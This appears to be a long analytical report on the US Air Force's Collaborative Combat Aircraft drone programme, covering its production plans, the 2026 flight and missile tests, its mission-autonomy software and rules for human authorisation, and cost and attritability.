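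Meink then announced a much bigger goal on 14 September: at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). In the same speech, he promised 500 Massed Modular Aircraft by 2032. These cheaper drones are meant to replace the MQ-9 Reaper and don't count towards the CCA total.

### What exists now

The Air Force has not published a count of its CCAs. Photographs in TWZ's June 2026 article *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production* show three prototypes of each type, so the companies had built at least six by then.

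Anduril's first production aircraft came off the assembly line in July, and Meink said in September that both companies' lines were producing aircraft. On 18 September a new FQ-42 arrived at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for testing, according to *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* (Stassis, 2026). It may be a production aircraft or a late addition to the test fleet. Either way, publicly reported deliveries from the production lines are in single figures.

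The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada already tests CCAs in exercises and works out how squadrons should use them. In May 2025, the Air Force named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for a CCA unit that could deploy at short notice. That unit would still need aircraft, maintainers and training. Ryan reports in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the aircraft were still in development and not in operational service in July 2026. No later report describes a combat unit with CCAs, so none appear to have been fielded.

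The June production contracts cover the first three lots, or production batches, but the number of aircraft on order is unclear. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the service would award the first lot once the 2027 budget was approved. He did not disclose the value of the contracts, the size of each lot or how the two companies would share them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. He said the goal of 150 aircraft was a minimum for the total across the lots. Those 150 aircraft remain mostly a plan until the Air Force orders each lot.

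The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to start buying Increment 1. At the Air Force's ceiling of about $30 million per aircraft, that would pay for a first lot of around 33 if none of it went on spare parts or support equipment. Seck's figure of $1.1 billion would pay for about 37.

A fleet of 150 would be 15 per cent of the eventual 1,000. At Kendall's ratio of two per crewed fighter, it would be enough for 75 fighters.

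Reaching 500 aircraft by 2032 would require much faster production than reaching 150 by 2030. If the Air Force received 150 aircraft evenly between October 2026 and September 2030, it would get about three a month, then need 13 a month to receive the other 350 by the end of 2032. A steady pace toward 500 from the start would require nearly seven a month and deliver about 320 by September 2030. The Air Force must therefore expect either to beat its goal of 150 comfortably or to quadruple production around 2030.

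In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help meet increased demand, according to *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up* (Trevithick, 2026). Anduril plans to build its aircraft at a new factory in Columbus, Ohio. Mark Shushnar, Anduril's vice president for autonomous airpower, says the company has already used its full-rate production methods and tools on the prototypes. That should expose some manufacturing problems early, though building a few aircraft that way is much easier than building several every month.

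### What the two aircraft are for

Both aircraft will start out as missile carriers for air combat. A crewed fighter can carry a limited number of missiles, and its pilot takes a risk by flying close enough to use them. A CCA can carry additional missiles forward while the fighter stays further back. The Air Force also wants later versions to attack ground targets, gather intelligence and jam enemy radars.

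The main weapon in tests has been the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that can hit aircraft beyond visual range. The FQ-42A can carry it in an internal bay, while the FQ-44A has carried it outside the fuselage. The FQ-42A's experimental predecessor was designed more for endurance than for speed and manoeuvrability. Army Recognition describes the FQ-44A as optimised for aggressive manoeuvring. The Air Force now calls the FQ-42A the Vengeance and has kept Anduril's name, Fury, for the FQ-44A.

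Range matters because American bases in the Pacific are far apart and within reach of Chinese missiles. Shushnar says the FQ-44A can fly far enough to deploy anywhere in the world and can use short runways. He also says its combat radius, the distance it can fly to a mission and still return, "significantly exceeds" that of current crewed fighters. He gave no figures, and he has a commercial interest in the aircraft. If he is right, the Air Force could keep some CCAs at small airfields away from the main bases, which would give China more places to attack.

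### The crash and the missile tests

A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in California. General Atomics blamed the crash on the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses these figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces, and both change with the load of fuel and weapons. A bad estimate can make it correct too much or too little, and an aircraft that has just taken off has very little time to recover.

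The company changed the software, and the YFQ-42A returned to flight in May. DefenseScoop reports a pause of about a month, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports about six weeks. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the decision to award General Atomics a production contract.

That is a reasonable position if the software fix was sound. One crash among a few prototypes is weak evidence of how often the production aircraft will fail. But the fault was in flight autonomy, which must work before the Air Force can rely on anything more ambitious.

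The Air Force chose both aircraft for production before either had fired a missile. Until then they had only carried inert AIM-120s, to check that the aircraft could fly safely with them. The first firing came in July, when a YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 at a digital target, meaning one simulated in data. On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay in a test over the Mojave Desert, also at a digital target.

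These tests can show that a missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the aircraft can pass it targeting data, but not whether the missile would hit an enemy jet that was manoeuvring and jamming. CCAs flew in formation with each other for the first time this autumn (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Formation flying is basic to having several drones accompany a fighter, and the Air Force did not achieve it until nearly five months after the production decision.

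Overlapping testing and production saves time but makes problems found late more expensive to fix. If a test in 2028 shows that the weapons bay needs a stronger door, the companies will have to change the production line and refit every FQ-42A already built.

### Why the Air Force split the order

The Air Force reopened the production contest to all five original companies, but kept the two whose prototypes it had paid to develop. Helfrich said it judged them on schedule, cost and whether they could deliver the performance needed to have at least 150 operational aircraft by the end of the decade. The outcome was not very surprising, because the other three had no Air Force-funded prototype flying.

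Buying both designs preserves some competition. General Atomics and Anduril have an "equal opportunity" to receive orders, and Helfrich said the numbers would depend partly on how well each delivers. If one company falls behind, the Air Force can buy more from the other. A fault that grounds one design also would not necessarily ground the whole fleet. TWZ adds that the aircraft are different enough to give the Air Force more tactical options from the start.

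With two designs, the Air Force needs two sets of spare parts and two maintenance courses, and the production run for each design is smaller. The Air Force won't let other companies compete for later Increment 1 lots, so competition could disappear if either company struggles badly.

The Air Force bought the mission software separately for a related reason, to avoid depending on one company for every upgrade. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this "software sold separately". The government owns a technical standard for connecting mission software to the aircraft, and software that follows it should be easy to move between the two aircraft types.

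CCA has better odds of making this work than Replicator had with its drone boats, because it has only two types of aircraft at first, a common standard and several years for testing. But three companies are still competing to supply the main program, and the Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027, about a year after it committed to the airframes.

### Increment 2 and the other services

The Air Force had not settled what it wanted from Increment 2 by June 2026. Officials had expected to award contracts to several companies, possibly including foreign ones, in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. But *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) reported that Meink was leaning towards a cheaper, simpler aircraft and that a decision could take another year. The delay may be sensible, since exercises with Increment 1 could show which expensive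 features pilots can do without. It also makes Increment 2 unlikely to supply large numbers of aircraft before the early 2030s.

Northrop Grumman, which lost out in Increment 1, has built a new contender, Talon Blue, with its own money. The Air Force designated it YFQ-48A in December 2025 and called it "a strong contender" (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force designates Northrop Grumman's Talon prototype as YFQ-48A*). It has since flown, according to a 3 October report (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*). The designation does not commit the Air Force to buy the aircraft, and Northrop Grumman still needs a customer for it.

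The Marine Corps expects its first MQ-58 Valkyries, made by Kratos, in 2029. The Navy's programme was still at a very early stage in June 2026, according to TWZ. Both services coordinate closely with the Air Force, so its delays or successes may affect what they buy.

### Outside assessments

In November 2025 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the Air Force had planned adequately for testing, building and using CCAs in large numbers, and for storing and transporting hundreds of them. It suggested that Congress could ask for a report on storage and maintenance. The House Armed Services Committee had already asked for a briefing on moving from prototypes to full-scale production, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked whether the Experimental Operations Unit was duplicating other tests.

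The Air Force has partial answers. Officials say people can do much of their CCA training in simulators, so the aircraft will fly less and need less maintenance. This makes storage more important, because jets that rarely fly still have to work when a war starts. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* describes how the companies test their own aircraft, evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base in California check them independently, and the Experimental Operations Unit assesses their use in operations. The unit has also taken CCAs to Creech for an exercise in operating from dispersed bases, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech*. In August 2026 five companies brought portable control stations to Ohio for tests in similar conditions, according to a U.S. Air Force list of programme milestones.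 These exercises address how to run a few aircraft from a rough airfield, which is a much smaller problem than supplying hundreds across the Pacific.

GAO does not appear to have published a review of CCA, and its July 2026 assessment of major weapons has no chapter on the programme. According to the assessment, the average major programme now takes more than 12 years to deliver a capability. If CCA delivers useful aircraft by the end of 2030, it will have taken about seven years from the first design contracts. That would be impressive, although it compares a plan with an average that already includes many programmes' delays.

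GAO also found that programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes often began with immature technologies and then struggled to deliver anything troops could use. It recommended that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The Air Force's decision to buy CCA software separately follows much the same logic, although the recommendation was not about CCA. Buying it separately lets factories start work before the software is finished. An FQ-44A with unfinished mission software can still fly and carry missiles, but it can't yet do the job the Air Force is buying it for.

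## How a pilot commands a Collaborative Combat Aircraft and what its software decides

A pilot commands a CCA with short instructions, such as to patrol an area or attack a particular aircraft, and software decides how to carry them out. The Air Force says only a person can decide to fire. The 2026 tests fit that description, but officials have published little about the choices the software makes while carrying out instructions, or about what the aircraft does when it loses contact with the people directing it.

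Flight autonomy and mission autonomy are separate software on a CCA, and the mission software can come from a different company than the aircraft.

### One mission in order

An F-22 pilot might have one FQ-44 to help guard a stretch of sky against enemy fighters. The Air Force will initially pair CCAs only with the F-22, though it is considering several other fighters (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The F-22 has a single seat, so its pilot must direct the drone while flying and fighting.

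Judging from how uncrewed aircraft usually work, people would probably load the FQ-44 before take-off with a route, areas to stay out of, and a fuel level at which it must turn back. The best official evidence for such limits is General Dale White's remark, in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that CCAs can carry out the steps of firing a weapon "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". White did not say what those parameters are or whether a pilot can change them in flight.

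Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and landed autonomously on its first flight, according to Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force achieves breakthrough in pilot drone teaming with F-22 test*. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that Anduril had planned to fly semi-autonomously from the start because it expected to "leapfrog" parts of the testing that way.

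A person presumably orders the launch. After that, the flight software adjusts the control surfaces far too often for anyone to approve each movement. An error in flight control can crash the aircraft, as happened with a YFQ-42A in April 2026.

Once both aircraft are in the air, the pilot tells the FQ-44 what to do. The most detailed public descriptions of these instructions come from tests with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that the company has used as a stand-in for CCAs for more than five years. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) describes an F-22 pilot directing an MQ-20 from a tablet in the cockpit on 21 October 2025. In a later test, the pilot told the MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage simulated threats, according to The Aviationist's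 *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

Some of these instructions leave much more undecided than others. A new waypoint specifies exactly where the aircraft should go. A combat air patrol means holding over an area, ready to intercept whatever enters it, so software may have to choose when to turn and how fast to fly. An order to engage a threat leaves even more to decide.

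Part of that work is geometry. Suppose an enemy jet is 45 kilometres due north of the FQ-44, flying east at 12 kilometres a minute, and the FQ-44 can fly at 15. If the FQ-44 heads for the enemy's present position, it will get there in three minutes, when the enemy will be 36 kilometres further east. It must aim ahead instead, and on a heading of about 53 degrees east of north it will meet the enemy after five minutes, having flown 75 kilometres to the enemy's 60. With a long-range missile it could fire well before then, but it would still have to predict where the enemy was going.

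The rest requires tactical judgement. The FQ-44 could approach high or low, and it could switch on a sensor that helps it find the enemy but also gives away its own position. A pilot could decide these things with more detailed orders but would then have less attention for the F-22, so software probably makes many of these choices. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* quotes David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, as saying that the software in an MQ-20 demonstration had used onboard sensors to "make independent decisions" as well as execute commands from the F-22. He was promoting the product and did not say which decisions he meant.

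To attack something it cannot see, the FQ-44 needs a track, a running estimate of an object's position, speed and direction. In combat, the track might come from a radar aircraft, the F-22 or the FQ-44 itself.

The pilot authorising an attack would then rely on the same track as the drone. If a person or software has already labelled a friendly jet as hostile, the pilot may approve the shot in good faith. Officials have not explained who would apply that label on a CCA mission, or how much of the supporting evidence the pilot would see.

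### Who authorised the missile launches

A human operator authorised the YFQ-44A's missile launch in July 2026. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) quotes a statement from Anduril's Mark Shushnar that the software received a target track, "an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and the YFQ-44A fired as instructed. This matches the Air Force's rule that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon.

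The operator was probably at a ground station. Crewed fighters flew alongside CCAs that summer, but their pilots did not control the CCAs, and no F-22 pilot directed one until October. The July test shows that a remote operator can order a CCA to fire, but it is much weaker evidence that a fighter pilot could do so during combat.

It is also unclear how much the operator left to the software. Shushnar's wording could describe either an order to fire at once or an order to attack that let the software choose the moment. White's remark about carrying out the firing sequence autonomously suggests that the software handled at least some of the steps between the order and the launch.

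A person very likely also authorised the second launch, by a YFQ-42A in November, but the evidence is less direct. This conclusion relies on the Air Force's rule, which covers every CCA, rather than on an account of the test. An Air Force release quoted in Rogoway (2026), *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*, mentions operator commands, but only for earlier flights on which the missile stayed attached.

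### What happens if the link fails

Officials have not explained what a CCA will do when it loses its link to the operator, and this is the most important part of the mission they have left unexplained. A CCA is supposed to fly ahead of crewed fighters into areas where an enemy will try to jam its communications. The Air Force says an operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which cannot be literally true while nobody can reach the aircraft. It may mean that the aircraft would stay within limits people had set earlier, but this is a weaker form of control because those people could no longer respond to anything new.

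On patrol, the FQ-44 could wait for the link to recover or go home, and neither involves a decision to use force.

The harder case is when the link fails just after the pilot has authorised an attack. Requiring the aircraft to abort would let an enemy stop attacks by jamming the radio, but allowing it to continue would mean nobody could cancel the attack if the target turned out to be a friendly aircraft. The Air Force would have to decide before the mission which risk to accept.

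An authorisation can also become unreliable with time. An enemy jet flying at 15 kilometres a minute could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position after two minutes. If the FQ-44 loses track of the jet and then detects an aircraft in that area, its software has to judge whether this is the jet the pilot authorised it to attack or another one. In practice the software would be choosing what to shoot at, even though officials could describe this as finishing an attack that a person authorised.

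The aircraft still has a part in the attack after it launches a missile. At long range, an AIM-120 normally relies on updates from the aircraft that fired it until its own radar can find the target. A CCA that loses contact with its pilot after firing may therefore have to decide whether to keep guiding the missile.

### How one company's software can run on another's aircraft

Every software supplier must comply with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the government-owned standard for connecting mission software to the aircraft.

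In simplified terms, the mission software works out where the aircraft should go and sends the instruction in a standard format. The aircraft's own flight controls turn that instruction into movements of the engine and control surfaces, so the mission software doesn't need to include details of how a particular jet moves its tail. Information from the sensors and weapons goes back to the mission software.

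Six suppliers and two aircraft types would need up to 12 custom connections without a standard. A shared standard requires only eight, one for each supplier and each aircraft type. If the Air Force expanded to five aircraft types, it would need 11 standard connections instead of up to 30 custom ones.

The Air Force validated the architecture in February 2026. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes a flight in which Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software directed the YFQ-42A through A-GRA. Someone switched on the autonomy from a ground console, and an operator on the ground then sent the aircraft commands.

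This is good evidence that the basic idea works, since the software and the aircraft came from different companies. Flights that November strengthened the evidence because they used mission software from Shield AI, which makes neither of the CCA designs. But a ground operator sending commands in a test is an easy case, and running a program on one aircraft is simpler than moving it to another and getting equally good tactics.

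The FQ-44's external missiles are more likely to show up on radar than those in the FQ-42's internal bay. The two jets also turn, accelerate and use fuel differently. A plan that suits one could work poorly for the other, even if every message between the software and the aircraft is in the right format. Suppliers will still have to adjust and test their software for each type.

A-GRA is a set of rules for connecting programs, and the government's own autonomy software is one of the programs that can use such rules. The Aviationist says the F-22 carried this software in the test reported in February. The software lets the Air Force run tests without waiting for a company to finish its product.

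### The contest to supply the mission software

According to the U.S. Air Force announcement of the June 2026 awards, six companies hold contracts that let them compete for CCA software work over six years, but only Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI received money for the first phase of the current contest. The other three are General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Some reports differ from the announcement and say that the Air Force funded all six.

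The contest has two six-month phases. The Air Force will evaluate the three companies' progress after the first phase, make a second round of awards, and choose a main supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. If the first phase began with the June awards, it ends in mid-December 2026.

All three funded companies have flown their software on a CCA. Anduril's Lattice handled the July missile launch, Collins's Sidekick flew the YFQ-42A in February, and Shield AI's Hivemind ran the formation flights in November. These tests don't show which company is ahead, because each program had a different task. Shield AI and Collins's parent company, RTX, also had something of a head start, since Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that both were on contract for CCA autonomy.

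Anduril is unusual in supplying both aircraft and software. If the Air Force chooses its software, that software could fly General Atomics' FQ-42, which competes with Anduril's own FQ-44 for orders. General Atomics would then depend on a rival for much of what makes its aircraft useful to a pilot. A government-owned standard gives General Atomics some protection, because the Air Force could put another supplier's software on the FQ-42.

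The payment terms are meant to keep the winner working hard. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives crews a combat capability that matches their needs and feedback. It can also buy licences from any of the six companies at any time during the six years, and could therefore replace the winner. That threat will weaken if the losing companies move their engineers to other work.

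Tying pay to crews' opinions could also affect how much the software decides. Pilots may prefer a wingman that behaves predictably, even when a less obvious manoeuvre would work better, and that would restrain autonomy. They may also reward software that prompts them less often in a busy cockpit, which would encourage autonomy. It isn't obvious which preference will be stronger.

### What the 2026 tests involved

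The table compares the main flight tests of CCAs in 2026. A dash means that the accounts cited here do not settle the point.

| Test | Aircraft | Mission software | Who gave the orders | Combat element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture flight, February | YFQ-42A | Collins's Sidekick | Operator on the ground | None reported |
| Missile launch, July | YFQ-44A | Anduril's Lattice | Operator, probably on the ground | Inert missile, digital target |
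| Control by a fighter, October | One YFQ-44A | – | F-22 pilot | Simulated combat tasks |
| Formation flight, reported in November | More than one CCA | Shield AI's Hivemind | – | Tactics for long-range air combat |
| Missile launch, November | YFQ-42A | – | – | AIM-120, digital target |

The October test came closest to how the Air Force intends to use the aircraft. The pilot, whom the service called an airborne "quarterback", gave one YFQ-44A high-level directives while its software flew the manoeuvres. Anduril had earlier tried this arrangement with the software in simulation, and then with the real hardware connected to a simulation. The flight showed that the connection works in the air and that a pilot can use it.

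It did not show how well the arrangement would work with the pilot under pressure. The pilot had one drone, whereas Frank Kendall assumed two for each fighter, and the combat tasks were simulated. With two drones and several real opponents, the pilot might have to give orders faster, or give broader orders and leave more decisions to the software.

In the November formation flights, Hivemind coordinated several aircraft. Stassis reports that they carried out beyond-visual-range tactics against enemy aircraft, which are used when the two sides fight from too far away to see each other. Aircraft in such a fight have to coordinate, so one might turn towards the enemy to attract attention while another moves into position to fire. If software assigns these roles, it is doing some of the task allocation that Replicator's buyers wanted for much larger groups of drones. But carrying out tactics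 in a test is much easier than beating pilots who are trying to defeat them.

The two missile launches tested the weapon more than the autonomy. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) places the second launch over the China Lake range in California and describes the missile as live. That word can be misleading, because the Air Force also called the July launch a "live-fire" test, although a spokesperson told Air Force Times that the missile was inert (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). "Live fire" here means that the aircraft launched a real missile, with or without an explosive warhead.

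General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, stressed that the July test was more than a missile dropping off a wing, because "it was tracking the target". Tests in other countries have gone further by using physical targets. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 in December 2025 that successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone. A Turkish Kizilelma also fired at a physical target that month.

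The Air Force also planned to bring CCAs into Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise. In September, Trevithick (2026) described it in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft and other forces. Such an exercise could expose problems that don't arise in small tests, such as two people giving one drone conflicting orders or too many aircraft competing for the same radio links.

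Software had flown aircraft in much closer fights before any CCA existed. In 2023, AI programs controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, while safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over. TWZ has since reported that the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet acting as the enemy.

### What "semi-autonomous" covers

The Air Force usually calls CCAs "semi-autonomous", although its photo caption in *Test phase*, by Healy (2026), calls the YFQ-44A used in the July test an "autonomous aircraft". Neither term makes clear which decisions are left to the software. Software does almost all the flying. In the one weapon launch with a clear public account, a person ordered the attack and the aircraft fired.

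"Semi-autonomous" fairly describes that launch, but the term would also cover much broader orders. The table lists four orders a pilot might plausibly give, from narrowest to broadest. They are illustrations, not commands from a CCA manual.

| Pilot's order | What the pilot decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at this aircraft now | The target and the moment | How to carry out the launch |
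| Attack this aircraft when you have a good shot | The target | When and from where to fire |
| Attack these four aircraft | The group of targets | The order of attack, as well as when and from where |
| Attack any hostile aircraft in this area for the next ten minutes | The area, the time and the kind of target | Which aircraft count as hostile, and everything above |

White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" would fit all four, since in each a pilot sets limits and software acts within them. The Air Force's promise that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" is stricter and seems to rule out the last. The middle two are harder to classify because a person has chosen every target, but the software decides when to release each missile. That conflicts with the promise on at least one natural reading, which is that only a person decides to release a weapon.

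The FQ-44 can carry the missile, fly to a firing position and launch, so the requirement for a human decision is at least partly a rule about how people use the aircraft rather than a limit on what it can do. The Air Force has not published how the aircraft enforces that rule. The check might be a line of code that waits for an approval message, or a separate device that blocks the missile without one. The device would be harder to change.

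If the check is only in the software, an update could remove it without changing the airframe, sensors or missiles. The last order in the table would also need software that can reliably tell hostile aircraft from friendly and civilian ones. None of the tests described above shows that a CCA can do this. But a company could develop that ability for a harmless purpose, such as warning the pilot about approaching aircraft, and the Air Force could later let the aircraft act on its own identifications.

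The common architecture would make such a change easier, because it is meant to let the Air Force replace mission software quickly and cheaply. That is sensible for fixing faults and responding to new enemy tactics. But the Air Force could use the same process to install software with broader permission to fire, possibly from a supplier that had lost the first contest.

The Pentagon's approval rules for autonomous weapons would slow this down, and so would testers' need for evidence that the software identifies targets correctly. Fighter pilots have a strong interest in that evidence, because a CCA that confuses friend and enemy could shoot down the jet it is supposed to protect. Their objections could matter a good deal, since the service's senior leaders are often former pilots.

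The pressure to loosen the requirement for a pilot's approval comes mainly from speed and jamming. Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 15 kilometres a minute, get 5 kilometres closer every ten seconds. A pilot who takes that long to read and approve a request may lose the first shot, and a jammed request may never arrive. In a war that was going badly, commanders could ask for broader permission in one area or for a few hours, and the Air Force could restore the stricter setting afterwards.

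## What attritable means for cost, losses and trust in software

An attritable machine is one that commanders can accept losing, but the Pentagon has never settled how cheap a machine must be to qualify. Officials have used the word for small attack drones and for aircraft costing up to $20 million. A low price is a good reason to let software do more of the flying, but a much weaker reason to let it choose targets, because a force that can accept losing a drone may still be unable to accept the drone hitting the wrong target.

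### Expendable, attritable and survivable machines

Attritable machines can return and fly again, but their commanders can accept losing them. They fall between expendable machines, which are used once, like missiles, and survivable ones, which are meant to return from nearly every mission and whose designers spend heavily on stealth or self-protection. DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), a Defense Department technical report, describes a spectrum with expendable drones at one end and crewed aircraft at the other.

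Official definitions differ on whether an attritable machine has to be reusable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon and the Air Force have applied the term to aircraft that are "routinely reusable" but cheap enough for a commander to risk. The Switchblade 600 doesn't meet that definition, since it blows up when it strikes, yet it was the first system the Pentagon named in a programme for attritable drones. Hicks used a looser definition in a London speech that Air University summarises, describing attritable platforms as uncrewed and built affordably, so that commanders could take more risk with them. The Army seems to treat recovery as optional, since it calls its Launched Effects, a family of drones that aircraft and vehicles can launch, "attritable or optionally recoverable".

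Officials and lawmakers have not agreed on what price makes an aircraft attritable. In 2020 the Air Force suggested $2 million to $20 million per aircraft, a range too wide to settle much. In 2023 the House of Representatives proposed capping the price of CCAs at $3 million for an expendable aircraft, $10 million for an attritable one and $25 million for an "exquisite" one, meaning a reusable aircraft whose loss would be unacceptable. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he did not know where the categories came from and that "they're not what we're doing", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force ‘Very Opposed’ to Lawmakers’ Proposed Cost Limits for CCAs*. The final law left the limits out. A year later the House Armed Services Committee complained that the Pentagon's definition "remains ambiguous" and asked what each service meant by it in dollars.

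The definition of "attritable" matters to the services because it affects which of their programmes qualify. Hicks and Sherman recall that at the steering group's first meeting on Replicator, in September 2023, one service asked for a clear definition that would not conflict with some of its other modernisation plans. They don't name the service or explain the conflict. The service may have worried that a strict price limit would make a more expensive drone it was already developing look like the wrong thing to buy.

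The Air Force did not want the label for CCA. Breaking Defense's *CCA fighter wingmen drones won't be 'attritable,' despite 'common misconception'* reports that Major General Scott Jobe, a planner at Air Combat Command, said in March 2023 that it was a "common misconception" that the aircraft would be attritable, although an earlier analysis by the service's Scientific Advisory Board had supported the idea. Jobe preferred the term "affordable mass". In The War Zone's *'Affordable Mass' Concept Driving Air Force's New Advanced Drone Initiative* (2023), he explains that commanders, rather than engineers at the design stage, should decide how much risk to take on each mission. Steve Fendley, who runs the drone division at Kratos, said he cannot design an aeroplane to be good for only five flights.

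Jobe's position is sensible because, as an article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues, a machine may be highly attritable in one setting and strategically indispensable in another. A commander with 40 CCAs can risk one to find an enemy radar, but probably couldn't with only two left at an island airfield and no more on the way.

The Air Force has since returned to the word "attritable" in describing a replacement for the MQ-9 Reaper, its main armed surveillance drone. The War Zone reports that the service wants a drone it can "use in a more attritable way". That wording at least makes attritability a matter of how people use the drone.

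### What the machines cost

The table gives the most useful public prices. They are not strictly comparable, since some are targets and others are estimates or averages.

| System | Price per unit | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, first contest | $5,000 | December 2025 | Pentagon's target |
| Drone Dominance, final contest | $2,300 | December 2025 | Pentagon's target for the last orders |
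| LUCAS | About $35,000 | December 2025 | Commonly reported estimate |
| Switchblade 600 | Well over $100,000 | After August 2025 | Press estimate |
| Army Launched Effects | About $501,000 | 2025 budget request | Request divided by number of systems |
| CCA Increment 1 | Less than about $30 million | June 2026 | Official ceiling; exact price classified |
| MQ-9 Reaper | About $30 million | 2023 | Press estimate |
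| F-35 | About $101 million | March 2026 | Average across recent production |

The Pentagon wants Drone Dominance prices to fall by 54 per cent as the number of drones in each round rises from 30,000 to 150,000, according to Lopez. Larger orders should help manufacturers spread the cost of their factories and negotiate for parts. In September 2026 officials described the drones from the second contest as cheaper and more capable than those from the first, Harper reports. That is encouraging, but the $2,300 target will be hard to reach while manufacturers are short of motors and batteries from outside China.

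The CCA's price is harder to follow. In 2023 Kendall suggested $20 million per aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *HASC CCA Proposal Would Require Significant Unit Cost Drop*. By February 2024 the Air Force was citing $25 million to $30 million for "exquisite" CCAs and forecasting a possible move towards attritable ones at $5 million to $10 million, according to Aviation Today. The Increment 1 aircraft have been discussed in the higher range since. At $27.5 million, the middle of that range, an Increment 1 aircraft would cost more than the top of the Air Force's 2020 range for attritable aircraft, and more than the House wanted to pay for an exquisite CCA.

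Officials usually express the CCA's price goal as about a third of the price of an F-35, so the goal gets easier to meet as the F-35 gets more expensive. An F-35 cost $80 million in 2023, a third of which is about $27 million, while a third of the 2026 average is about $34 million. Some of the increase may reflect a different mix of F-35 variants. The CCA could therefore have become about a quarter more expensive and still met its goal.

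There is no sign that it did. Helfrich said in March 2026 that the Air Force was doing "much better" than a third, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*. He declined to give the price, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

Replicator's prices are even less clear. Dividing its budget of roughly $1 billion by an assumed 3,000 machines gives about $333,000 each, but that average probably doesn't match the price of any machine it bought. Part of the money paid for coordinating software and for making different systems work together, and a large boat costs far more than a small reconnaissance drone.

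Suppose $250 million went on software, testing and integration, and another $250 million on 100 boats at $2.5 million each. The other 2,900 machines would have cost about $172,000 each on average, roughly half the simple average. These amounts are invented, but they show how much a few expensive items can distort the average. Whoever nominated hardware for the second tranche also had to pay for it, so the $1 billion may leave out some of what the services spent, which would make the simple average too low.

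### When a lost CCA costs less than a lost fighter

Whether a CCA is cheap enough to risk depends on how often the enemy shoots it down as well as on its price. For a single flight, or sortie:

expected airframe cost per sortie = unit cost × probability of loss

A CCA priced at $27.5 million can cost more in losses per sortie than a crewed fighter priced at $90 million, which is about halfway between the F-35's 2023 and 2026 prices. Nobody knows what the loss rates would be in a war with China, so the ones here are illustrative. If the Air Force loses the CCA on 5 per cent of sorties, each sortie costs an average of $1.375 million in destroyed aircraft. If it loses the fighter on 1 per cent, the average is $0.9 million.

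On airframe cost alone, the CCA is the better choice only if its loss rate is below about 3.3 times the fighter's. That limit is the fighter's price divided by the CCA's, so it is sensitive to both prices.

| CCA price | Fighter price | Break-even loss rate for the CCA |
|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million | $90 million | 12 times the fighter's |
| $20 million | $90 million | 4.5 times |
| $27.5 million | $90 million | 3.3 times |
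| $30 million | $80 million | 2.7 times |

Commanders could therefore take risks with a $5 million to $10 million aircraft that would make little financial sense with the Increment 1 designs.

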